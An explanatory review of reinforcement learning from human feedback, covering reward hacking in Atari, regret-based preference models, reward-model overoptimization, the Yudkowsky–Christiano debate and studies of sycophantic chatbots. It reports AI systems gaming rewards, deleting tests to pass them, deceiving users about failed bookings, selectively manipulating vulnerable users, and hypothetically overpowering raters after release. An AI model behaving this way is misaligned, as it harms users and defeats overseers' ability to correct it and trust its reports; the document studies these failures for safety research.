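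In the three-state world with e at 1/100, the learned reward for the stepping stone would be 18.6, so staying there would average 18.6 per step, while moving on would average about 0.4. A third theorem shows that training then selects the worst policy for every e below 1 if M exceeds (1 + e + e²) / (1 − e²). That threshold is about 1.01 when e is 1/100 and 1.08 when e is 1/15. The judge in this theorem knows the correct value of every state, so better information would not help. Longer clips would bring the learned reward closer to the true one, but even slight confusion can cause the problem.

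Confusing means with ends matters much less when training scores a chatbot on single answers. The episode ends with the score, so the system cannot collect more reward by staying at an intermediate step. The score should also express value, because someone judging a flood plan should count everything the plan leads to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar argument about ChatGPT and related models in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). They interpret the learned score as a measure of how close a reply comes to the best available one, with later consequences included. Under that interpretation, the highest-scoring reply is the right choice, and training doesn't need to add up later rewards. The danger is greater for systems that take many steps and collect a learned reward at each one.

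### Evidence from Atari games

The best-known example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained systems to play nine games using comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues describe how a system climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The system received learned reward for being on the way to the key, and it could collect that reward repeatedly but complete the level only once.

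Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of this kind only when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new system on it. When comparisons continued throughout training, the judge could rate such behaviour lower as soon as it became common.

The ladder is weaker evidence about human judgment than it first appears. In most of the experiments, the judge was a program that compared clips by their true game score, regardless of where a ladder might lead, and the frozen reward models seem to have come from those runs. Ibarz and colleagues instead link these exploits to imprecise timing, because reward models matched the game score less well over short periods. The system's behaviour looks the same whether the reward model gives reward slightly too early or the judge thinks ahead, but these are different faults.

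The study's human contractors provide more direct evidence. The researchers told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors did not always do so. In Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the system sometimes benefited from dropping the ball because it could then make an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the system became passive. They also preferred clips in which the system seemed to explore in a particular direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing.

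Systems trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on the program's comparisons in these three games. Labelling mistakes explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge, which was unusually sensitive to them. The contractors gave fresh feedback throughout training, but this did not prevent these failures.

The other examples in Marklund and colleagues' paper are hypothetical. One is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. The learned reward would probably be positive for the short periods of resistance. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the AI therapist might keep asking patients to resist for only a minute. The provider would presumably notice and correct this, but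 the system might then get stuck on another intermediate step.

Another example is a system whose task is to shut itself down. If each step towards shutdown earns reward, the system may earn the most by staying on and taking such steps indefinitely.

### Judges who report regret

In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, judges prefer the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

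regret of a clip = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

When outcomes depend partly on chance, the model compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action, so choosing the best action carries no regret even if it turns out badly. The sigmoid formula then uses the difference in regret in place of the usual difference in return.

Regret solves the stepping-stone problem because it subtracts the value the system already had at the start of the clip, so the system gets no credit just for being in a promising place. In the three-state world with e at 1/100, moving on has no regret, while each extra step on the stepping stone has a regret of about 1.19. Training that used these numbers as penalties would select the right policy.

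The regret model also solves a problem with tasks that can end at different times. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach an exit. If a learned reward function adds 2 to every step, the robot earns 1 point per step and does best by never leaving. The standard formula predicts the same choices between clips of equal length for both reward functions, so those comparisons cannot distinguish them. The regret model predicts different choices, because staying inside is a mistake under one reward function and correct under the other. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based choices identify the best policies even if the judges never make mistakes, which is a weaker result than recovering the person's full ranking of outcomes.

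To test the model on people, they taught participants the rewards in a simple delivery game and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The average penalty for wrong predictions was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the choice a person actually made, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Regret therefore predicts only slightly better, and neither model predicts people's choices well. With enough data, both led to near-optimal policies, but regret needed fewer choices.

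Regret requires judges to recognise good actions, and a judge who is wrong about how the world works may fail to do so. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a judge wants a robot to reach treasure on the right, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An AI system that knows the true layout, and assumes that she does too, would infer that something on the left is rewarding.

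The paper instead proposes learning the judge's rewards and her expectations about the future as two separate functions. In a simulation with 25 squares, this method recovered the same goal from two judges who had the same aim but different beliefs about the walls. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small world.

Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the judge's expectations about the future then cancelled out. Similarly, the town's officials could compare two building schedules that finish the same embankment on the same day. Their choices would show how much they mind the disruption, without mixing in what they expect from the embankment.

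### Teaching judges and misreading regret

Developers could also teach judges to choose the way a method assumes they do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the delivery game with three groups of 10 people. One group learned to calculate regret, another learned to add up the rewards in each clip, and the third learned neither. Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the formula they had been taught. Choices from the group that learned regret also led to near-optimal policies more often than choices from the untrained group.

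The benefit of regret training did not carry over to a new game with different rewards. The researchers suspect fatigue, because participants who had learned regret reported more difficulty concentrating and applying the method. Training in adding up rewards did carry over. However, in the original game, the reward functions learned from that group's choices performed comparatively poorly, even though teaching people to ignore what happens after the clip seems a direct way to prevent confusing means with ends.

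Another risk is that people's choices express regret but the training method treats them as reward. Knox and colleagues (2023) prove that this mistake would preserve the best policies if the reward model learned regret exactly. The best action in every state would score 0 and every other action would score less, so a system could never gain by looping.

A real reward model only approximates regret, and its zero point is arbitrary. If a loop has a positive total, the system will avoid finishing the task so that it can repeat the loop. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it should continue. The researchers compared this approach with choosing the action with the least learned regret. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the one predicted to do better did. Adding clips that continued after the task had ended, with no further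 reward, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### What judges think the system can do

The regret model assumes that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions this with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one further inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves. If a judge overestimates the car's ability and prefers the cliff road, training may teach an unreliable driver to take it.

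In their model, judges measure regret against how they imagine the system will behave, so believing it will act perfectly is not always most useful. If a judge's estimate of one action's value is off by d, and each step's reward counts g times as much as the one before, the trained system's return provably falls by at most d / (1 − g). The proof assumes that judges choose without error and that the system follows every choice. The guarantee is also loose, because the loss could be 100 times the judge's error when g is 0.99.

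They then simulated a grid with cliffs, varying how often the system moved at random and how often the judge assumed it did. When the system never moved at random, its average return was 7.9 if the judge knew this and 1.7 if the judge assumed 30% random moves. When half its moves were random, the return was −7.4 if the judge knew this and −8.5 if the judge assumed none were. But with 10% random moves, the return was higher when the judge wrongly assumed there were none (3.1) than when the judge knew the true rate (1.5).

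Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real judges. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the chance that the one who had seen the crash was more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other was. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only 138 of the 259 participants, 46 in each group, and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.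 This is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can change people's judgements, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary feedback.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling judges about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training continues. This could matter if the river town were choosing between a fixed wall and a cheaper barrier that an AI system must close before each flood. Two officials who agree about money and flood risk could rate the barrier differently because only one trusts the system to close it in time. Which of them is right depends on how reliable the system will be after training, and their own ratings may affect that.

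## What happens when a mistaken score is maximised

Officials who sometimes overrate a bad flood plan do limited damage if they read only three plans a year. An AI system trained on their ratings may in effect compare thousands of plans and propose the one with the highest predicted rating, which could easily be one they badly overrate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument on this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The essay lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and item 20 is about human feedback.

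### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument has four steps, some of them only implied in the essay:

1. Judges make systematic errors, which follow patterns that someone could predict.
2. The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, so a system that learns faithfully from ratings gets a wrong description of what people want.
3. A system that maximises the learned score looks for high scores wherever they occur, including in the cases that judges overrate.
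4. If the system is powerful enough, maximising the score kills the judges.

The first step is well supported. For example, raters missed more factual errors when a text sounded assertive. The second follows for any learner that is good enough at prediction. The fourth needs much more than a faulty flood map. It assumes a system capable of getting high ratings by deceiving or replacing the people who give them, a possibility Yudkowsky raises in another item in his essay.

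A made-up example illustrates the third step. An assistant drafts flood plans, and a sound draft is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. One draft in 1,000 has a flaw that the officials cannot see. They would rate every sound draft correctly, but they would give a flawed draft 12 when it is really worth −50. Their ratings would be off by only about 0.06 points on average. The assistant submits whichever draft they would rate highest.

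| Drafts compared | Chance that the chosen draft is flawed | Average rating | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | −27.9 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 12.0 | −50.0 |

Choosing among ten drafts is much better than taking the first one, but choosing among 100 is slightly worse, and choosing among 1,000 is far worse. The officials are equally accurate in every row, so whether their ratings are good enough depends on how many drafts the system chooses among.

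### How a slightly wrong score can be ruinous

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre asks Wentworth why a reward model that is a little off, in a predictable direction, should be catastrophic. Tyre would expect to lose some value where the model is wrong. Wentworth agrees that "a little off" is fine if the model is only a little off everywhere, but he worries that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in some situations. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people target it, and Wentworth says the law is about generalisation, not approximation.

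A short calculation supports him. If the score is within e of the true utility for every option, the top-scoring option's true utility is at most 2e below that of the best option. In the worst case, the score is e too high for the top-scoring option and e too low for the best one.

The same calculation shows that the score doesn't have to be right everywhere. The loss is at most the overrating of the chosen option plus the underrating of the best one, so rating terrible plans far too low does no harm. Wentworth similarly says that errors can matter less where both the score and the utility are very low. The system will choose well if it can't reach any badly overrated option and the score is about right for at least one good option. An option here means a whole course of action. In the three-state example, an error about a single state led the system to choose the worst policy, because it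 could collect the mistaken reward at every step.

Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he set himself a daily target for pages read and drifted towards lighter books. He sees this as simply a case of poor approximation. But it also fits Wentworth's description, since page counts may have tracked learning fairly well among the books Tyre used to read, and stopped doing so once he chose books for their page counts.

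Tyre accepts the main point, and adds that more capable AI will create options that nobody has thought of. This makes it hard to use the weaker requirement that ratings be accurate only for the options the system will reach, because developers do not know in advance which options those are.

### Whether enough examples would fix the target

Tyre then suggests giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of happy and unhappy situations, including a thousand unusual cases. He thinks this many examples might settle every question that matters. In that case, the system might still decide that simulated people are better than biological ones, which he could accept, but it would not fill the world with figures that act as if they are having fun but aren't conscious.

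Wentworth replies that the system would learn the concept easily but would not necessarily pursue it. Wherever ratings and happiness differ during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training favours a system that aims at the ratings. A trillion examples from the same judges would contain the same errors and mostly make the judges easier to predict.

Tyre objects that training would heavily penalise a system for, say, seizing its raters and forcing them to press the approval button. Wentworth replies that a system which understood its training could avoid doing this in a simulation, because the real raters would disapprove, and then do it to the real raters after its release. Tyre also suggests that a system might learn that hurting people is bad before it learns how ratings work, and that some of this might last. Wentworth thinks a system that mostly searches for ways to achieve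 a goal would keep fewer such habits than one that runs on learned impulses, as people partly do.

Tyre accepts the argument only tentatively, which seems reasonable because the argument depends on how future systems work internally. He notes that GPT-4 was already fairly general and may have been closer to a collection of rules of thumb than to a planner.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, from early 2026, agrees with Wentworth that the concept is the easy part. It argues that language models have been better than people at answering questions about human values since about GPT-4, but warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning can exploit its judge's mistakes, even when the judge is one of these models.

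Commenters on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* disagree about what current systems pursue. One argues that no known technique reliably makes a system care about real results instead of the evidence it receives, and that leading models still often aim to look successful. Another answers that developers can evidently shift a system towards real results, because earlier models deleted software tests to "pass" them more often than current models do. But deleted tests are easy to spot, so this progress shows that developers can correct errors they notice. That ability is much less help with a flood plan that fails in year 15.

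### Where Christiano disagrees

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with video clips, agrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there is probably no reward function we would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. He also lists as a known difficulty that a system trained on human judgments will eventually learn the judges' errors and repeat them in new situations, with catastrophic results.

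Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how the danger would arise. Yudkowsky expects developers to train systems at a safe level of ability and then rely on them at a far higher one. Christiano sees no reason for such a leap, because developers can keep training as systems gradually improve. He is most hopeful about reward functions that get smarter along with the system. In the drafts example, the officials would have to learn to spot the flaw before the assistant went from comparing ten drafts to comparing 1,000. Christiano agrees that people may get only one try with the first truly dangerous system, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

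Yudkowsky also says that people cannot tell from inspecting a powerful system's output whether its consequences will be good. Christiano answers that in almost every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

Christiano is surely right about many parts of a flood plan. An engineer who could never have designed the embankment may still be able to check its soil survey. But nobody can check today whether the council will pay for repairs in year 15. Christiano's list of difficulties includes bad actions with no recognisable consequences for many years. His gradual approach depends on people finding errors early enough to correct the ratings, which is least likely when outcomes are slow. Danger could also rise suddenly even if ability rises gradually. One commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* imagines several model versions that all seem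 harmless, followed by a slightly better one that can tamper with its own tests.

### Goods that the score leaves out

A score can also be wrong because it ignores something. The officials might rate plans on cost and flood protection, but not on what happens to the farms downstream. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when such an omission is harmful.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible. The paper's first theorem shows that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If any of them were higher, the robot could lower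 it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The harm from maximising a mistaken score depends on the person's utility function. Suppose a budget of 10 has to cover two goods, a and b, and the score counts only a.

| Utility | Even split | Everything spent on a |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 10 | 10 |
| √a + √b | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| ln(a) + ln(b) | 3.22 | No lower limit |

In the first row, the goods are perfect substitutes, so ignoring b loses no utility. In the second, ignoring b loses 29% of it. In the third, utility is −2.3 when b is 0.01 and −11.5 when b is a millionth, and it keeps falling as b approaches zero. Food and water are more like the third row, because no amount of one makes up for having none of the other.

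Their second theorem gives the general conditions for unlimited loss. Pick any level of utility, however low. Maximising any incomplete proxy is guaranteed to take the person down to that level or below it if:

- The affordable states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. In other words, changing any attribute far enough makes the world either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level.
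- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The sum a + b fails the first condition because it lets a gain in one good make up for any loss of the other. The square roots fail the second because b cannot go below zero, and the loss at zero is still moderate. The logarithms meet both conditions if we measure each good by its logarithm, which can fall without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two it included, utility rose at first and eventually fell below its starting point.

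Human ratings usually leave out less than these proxies do. If a plan would obviously ruin the downstream farms, the officials would probably notice and rate it lower. The theorem covers only things that never affect the score, such as damage that the officials can't see or that appears long after they have rated the plan.

The paper also proves that if a robot holds every omitted attribute at its current level, raising a suitably chosen proxy can only do good. In practice, someone would first have to know what the proxy omits. The paper's other remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals as some goods become scarce. This resembles Christiano's hope for reward functions that keep improving, and it also requires people to notice in time what is running out.

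### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising for a reward model's score goes wrong. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores and tracked how the larger model's score changed.

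They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, like the assistant choosing among drafts. The other was ordinary reinforcement learning. In both cases, the judge's score first rose and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new answers have moved from what the original model would write. The judge's score then followed these formulas:

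best-of-n: score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed more reliable under optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not exploit the reward model more than smaller ones did. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model worked no better than stopping early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

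Random error alone can't explain the fall in true worth. If a rating is the true worth plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of any gain in the rating is real, so the true worth keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

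These experiments used GPT-3-era models and treated the large reward model's scores as the truth. They therefore show what happens when another reward model's scores differ from the large model's. They leave out any difference between the large model's scores and what people actually want, which the researchers call their main limitation. If the large model made the same mistakes as the officials, the answers could start to get worse while its scores for them were still rising.

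The same pattern appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the language model directly on comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline.

### When a small average error still allows a large loss

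*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that developers cannot rely on a reward model just because it is accurate on average, since the result also depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors become rare very quickly as they get larger (a "light tail"), relaxing the penalty for drifting from the original model lets the best policies reach any level of utility. If extreme errors are more common (a "heavy tail"), some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original model.

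A policy can do this without drifting far from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a useless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1 million. If the policy gives it once in 1,000 times instead, the average score rises by about 1,000, while the other 99.9% of answers are as good or bad as before. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for simply picking the better of two answers, so the penalty hardly discourages the change.

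When Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models, the errors looked light-tailed. This is encouraging, but they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and could appear in future sources of reward. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes a related argument against Wentworth, that even unlimited optimisation of a flawed score can produce unlimited utility if utility has a heavier tail than the error. Another commenter replies that this treats the score as true utility plus well-behaved noise, when the score and utility may be almost unrelated in new situations. The first commenter agrees that assuming the error is independent of utility is a serious weakness.

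Even light-tailed errors matter more than an ordinary accuracy test suggests. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that training with a drift penalty weights answers exponentially by their scores. The ideal policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score / penalty strength). If the penalty strength is 0.5, overrating an answer by 2 points makes it about 55 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored answer. Standard tests leave out this weighting because they average the errors over answers from before the optimisation.

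For best-of-n, the worst error matters more than the average one, as it did with the flood drafts. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper limit on the loss, and this limit rises with the reward model's largest error. It also finds that a softer version, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, can reduce the damage when the reward model is poor. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the comparisons used to train the reward model to account for changes in the system's answers. Reweighting can make better use of existing judgments, but it can't provide judgments of kinds of answers that no judge has seen.

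Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh judgments k times along the way adds β × d × ln k to the final score, or about 1.4 × β × d for four rounds. But this is still the judge's score, and fresh judgments bring another risk if the judges can be misled.

### When ratings feed back into training

Tyre describes the risk as a kind of selection. A system misleads its judges by accident, and they catch only some of these cases. Training discourages the ones they catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so over many rounds the accidents can develop into skilled deception. Wentworth considers this selection a separate problem from Yudkowsky's item 20, and equally lethal. Tyre considers having people rate a fixed set of described outcomes instead, so that the system can't influence their ratings. But a reward model trained on those ratings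 would still have errors for the system to find.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated such a loop. Other language models played the users of a small chat model and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly trained the chat model, which already had normal safety training, on the results. The settings were personal support, travel bookings, advice to undecided people and political questions. In each setting, some harmful or dishonest behaviour would earn approval.

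Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users' harmful plans and agree with extreme opinions. When a booking failed in a way the user could not see, the model often reported success. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In the personal support setting, the researchers then made only a small share of users reward harmful encouragement. Even when this share was 2%, the model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. To see why, suppose 98% of users give 1 point for good advice and −1 for harmful encouragement, and the other 2% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.96 points, while giving each group what it rewards averages 1.00, the highest possible score. A developer who looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

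The remedies they tried were unreliable:

- Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the personal support setting. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests.
- Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.
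- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. With 2% vulnerable users, the difference disappeared completely.

No real people took part, so the study can't show how often users would reward such behaviour. The paper describes its advice setting as unrealistic, because harmful choices there led to good experiences for the user. In the main experiments, the descriptions of vulnerable users also included hints that they were gullible, though the result did not depend on those hints. The study is better evidence of what training does once exploitable feedback exists. Such feedback does exist. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering.

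Williams and colleagues expect paid judges to be harder to exploit than users. A system usually has no information about the particular judge who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn to exploit the errors that most judges share.

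## Approval now and outcomes later among people who use AI

In controlled experiments, people can approve of AI behaviour that serves them badly, but this may not hold when they ask a chatbot about a real quarrel or problem at work. To find out, researchers need people's ratings from the time of the conversation and a measure of what happened afterwards. Ideally, they also assign people to versions of the AI at random, because people who seek out a flattering chatbot may differ from people who don't. The RLHS shopping trial met these requirements, but its purchases were imaginary. Most studies of people's real problems meet only some of the requirements.

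### Flattery and apologies

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter users too much. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is to blame in personal disputes. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

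The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit voters had blamed them, and read one reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a reply or chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement, compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

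| | Imagined disputes, experiment 1 | Imagined disputes, experiment 2 | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise. The researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

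People reported these intentions straight after reading or chatting, so nobody knows how many friendships suffered. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering AI with one that disapproved and had no neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism.

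*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one study, 1,099 people considered conflicts after a single conversation with an AI. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from criticism making people reconsider, although blame and willingness to apologise are different measures. If so, ratings would still be a problem for training, because they would discourage that criticism.

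Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective. Many people apparently know that the conversation they enjoy most is not necessarily the one with the best advice, but asking them only which chatbot they prefer does not record this.

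### What changes after a few weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants in the US. The researchers assigned each person either to have 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a group that used no AI. The topics involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the sycophantic AI consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other versions. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time.

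The researchers suggest that an always-understanding AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points for people who used the sycophantic AI. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but the experiment did not vary the gap directly, so the explanation remains uncertain.

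Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, and other results showed no sign of harm. The two groups were similar in how much time they spent with other people, how understood they felt by them, how open they were to being wrong, and their general emotional well-being. The researchers chose topics where agreement could be harmful, so ordinary conversations with the same AI might have even less effect.

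*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. A control group discussed hobbies with it. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

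By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. They did not seem to be much more careful when more was at stake. Even for advice that would be hard to reverse or take a lot of time, more than 60% said they had followed it. (They do not follow everything, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.)

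People who followed personal advice tended to have better well-being, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. The personal-advice group as a whole did no better than the hobby group. Right after the conversation, its combined well-being score had changed by 0.09 less than the hobby group's. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

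A developer who rewarded the AI for how people felt at the end of a conversation would therefore have favoured conversations about hobbies, although neither kind of conversation had better outcomes after a few weeks. How people feel right after a conversation can understate its value as well as overstate it, because discussing a problem is often unpleasant.

The trial is good evidence that people act on AI advice, but it doesn't show that the advice was useless. Every group talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how people would have done without one. General well-being may also be too broad a measure to reflect the effect of seeing a doctor or asking for a raise. Participants reported their own behaviour, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. The researchers estimate that about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply without the filter.

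### Harms that users notice and harms they miss

Ratings could still be useful if people rate a chatbot lower after its advice has hurt them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence on this from conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They used an automated system to search for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the user could come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or hand over decisions that should reflect their own values.

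Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

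The ratings were more mixed when conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average. In one group of conversations, people accepted elaborate conspiracy theories, thanked Claude and then ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions. Ratings were far below average when users had let Claude's moral judgments replace their own or had acted against their values. For example, some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wrote that it "wasn't me".

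The natural explanation is that people give low ratings when they recognise harm, and someone who has accepted a false belief does not recognise it as false. But the system often identified the other two kinds of harm because the user expressed regret, so the low ratings in those cases partly reflect how the cases were selected. The system would have missed people who sent a similar message and never regretted it, or regretted it a week later.

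The comparison has other weaknesses. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also note that the ratings could reflect a genuine wish to defer to the AI. Some people may reasonably want someone else to write an awkward message for them.

Lost learning is another harm that users could easily miss. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on ideas they had used minutes earlier.

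The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the group without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers who relied on it to write or repair their code averaged under 40%, while twelve who asked it for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged 65% or more. The engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions.

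A manager who saw only the finished code could miss this difference. The summary compares speed and quiz scores but doesn't report whether the engineers preferred the kind of help that taught them less, so we can't tell whether their ratings would have revealed it. The experiment also doesn't show how much either group would remember a year later, or whether someone who always has an AI assistant would need to remember it.

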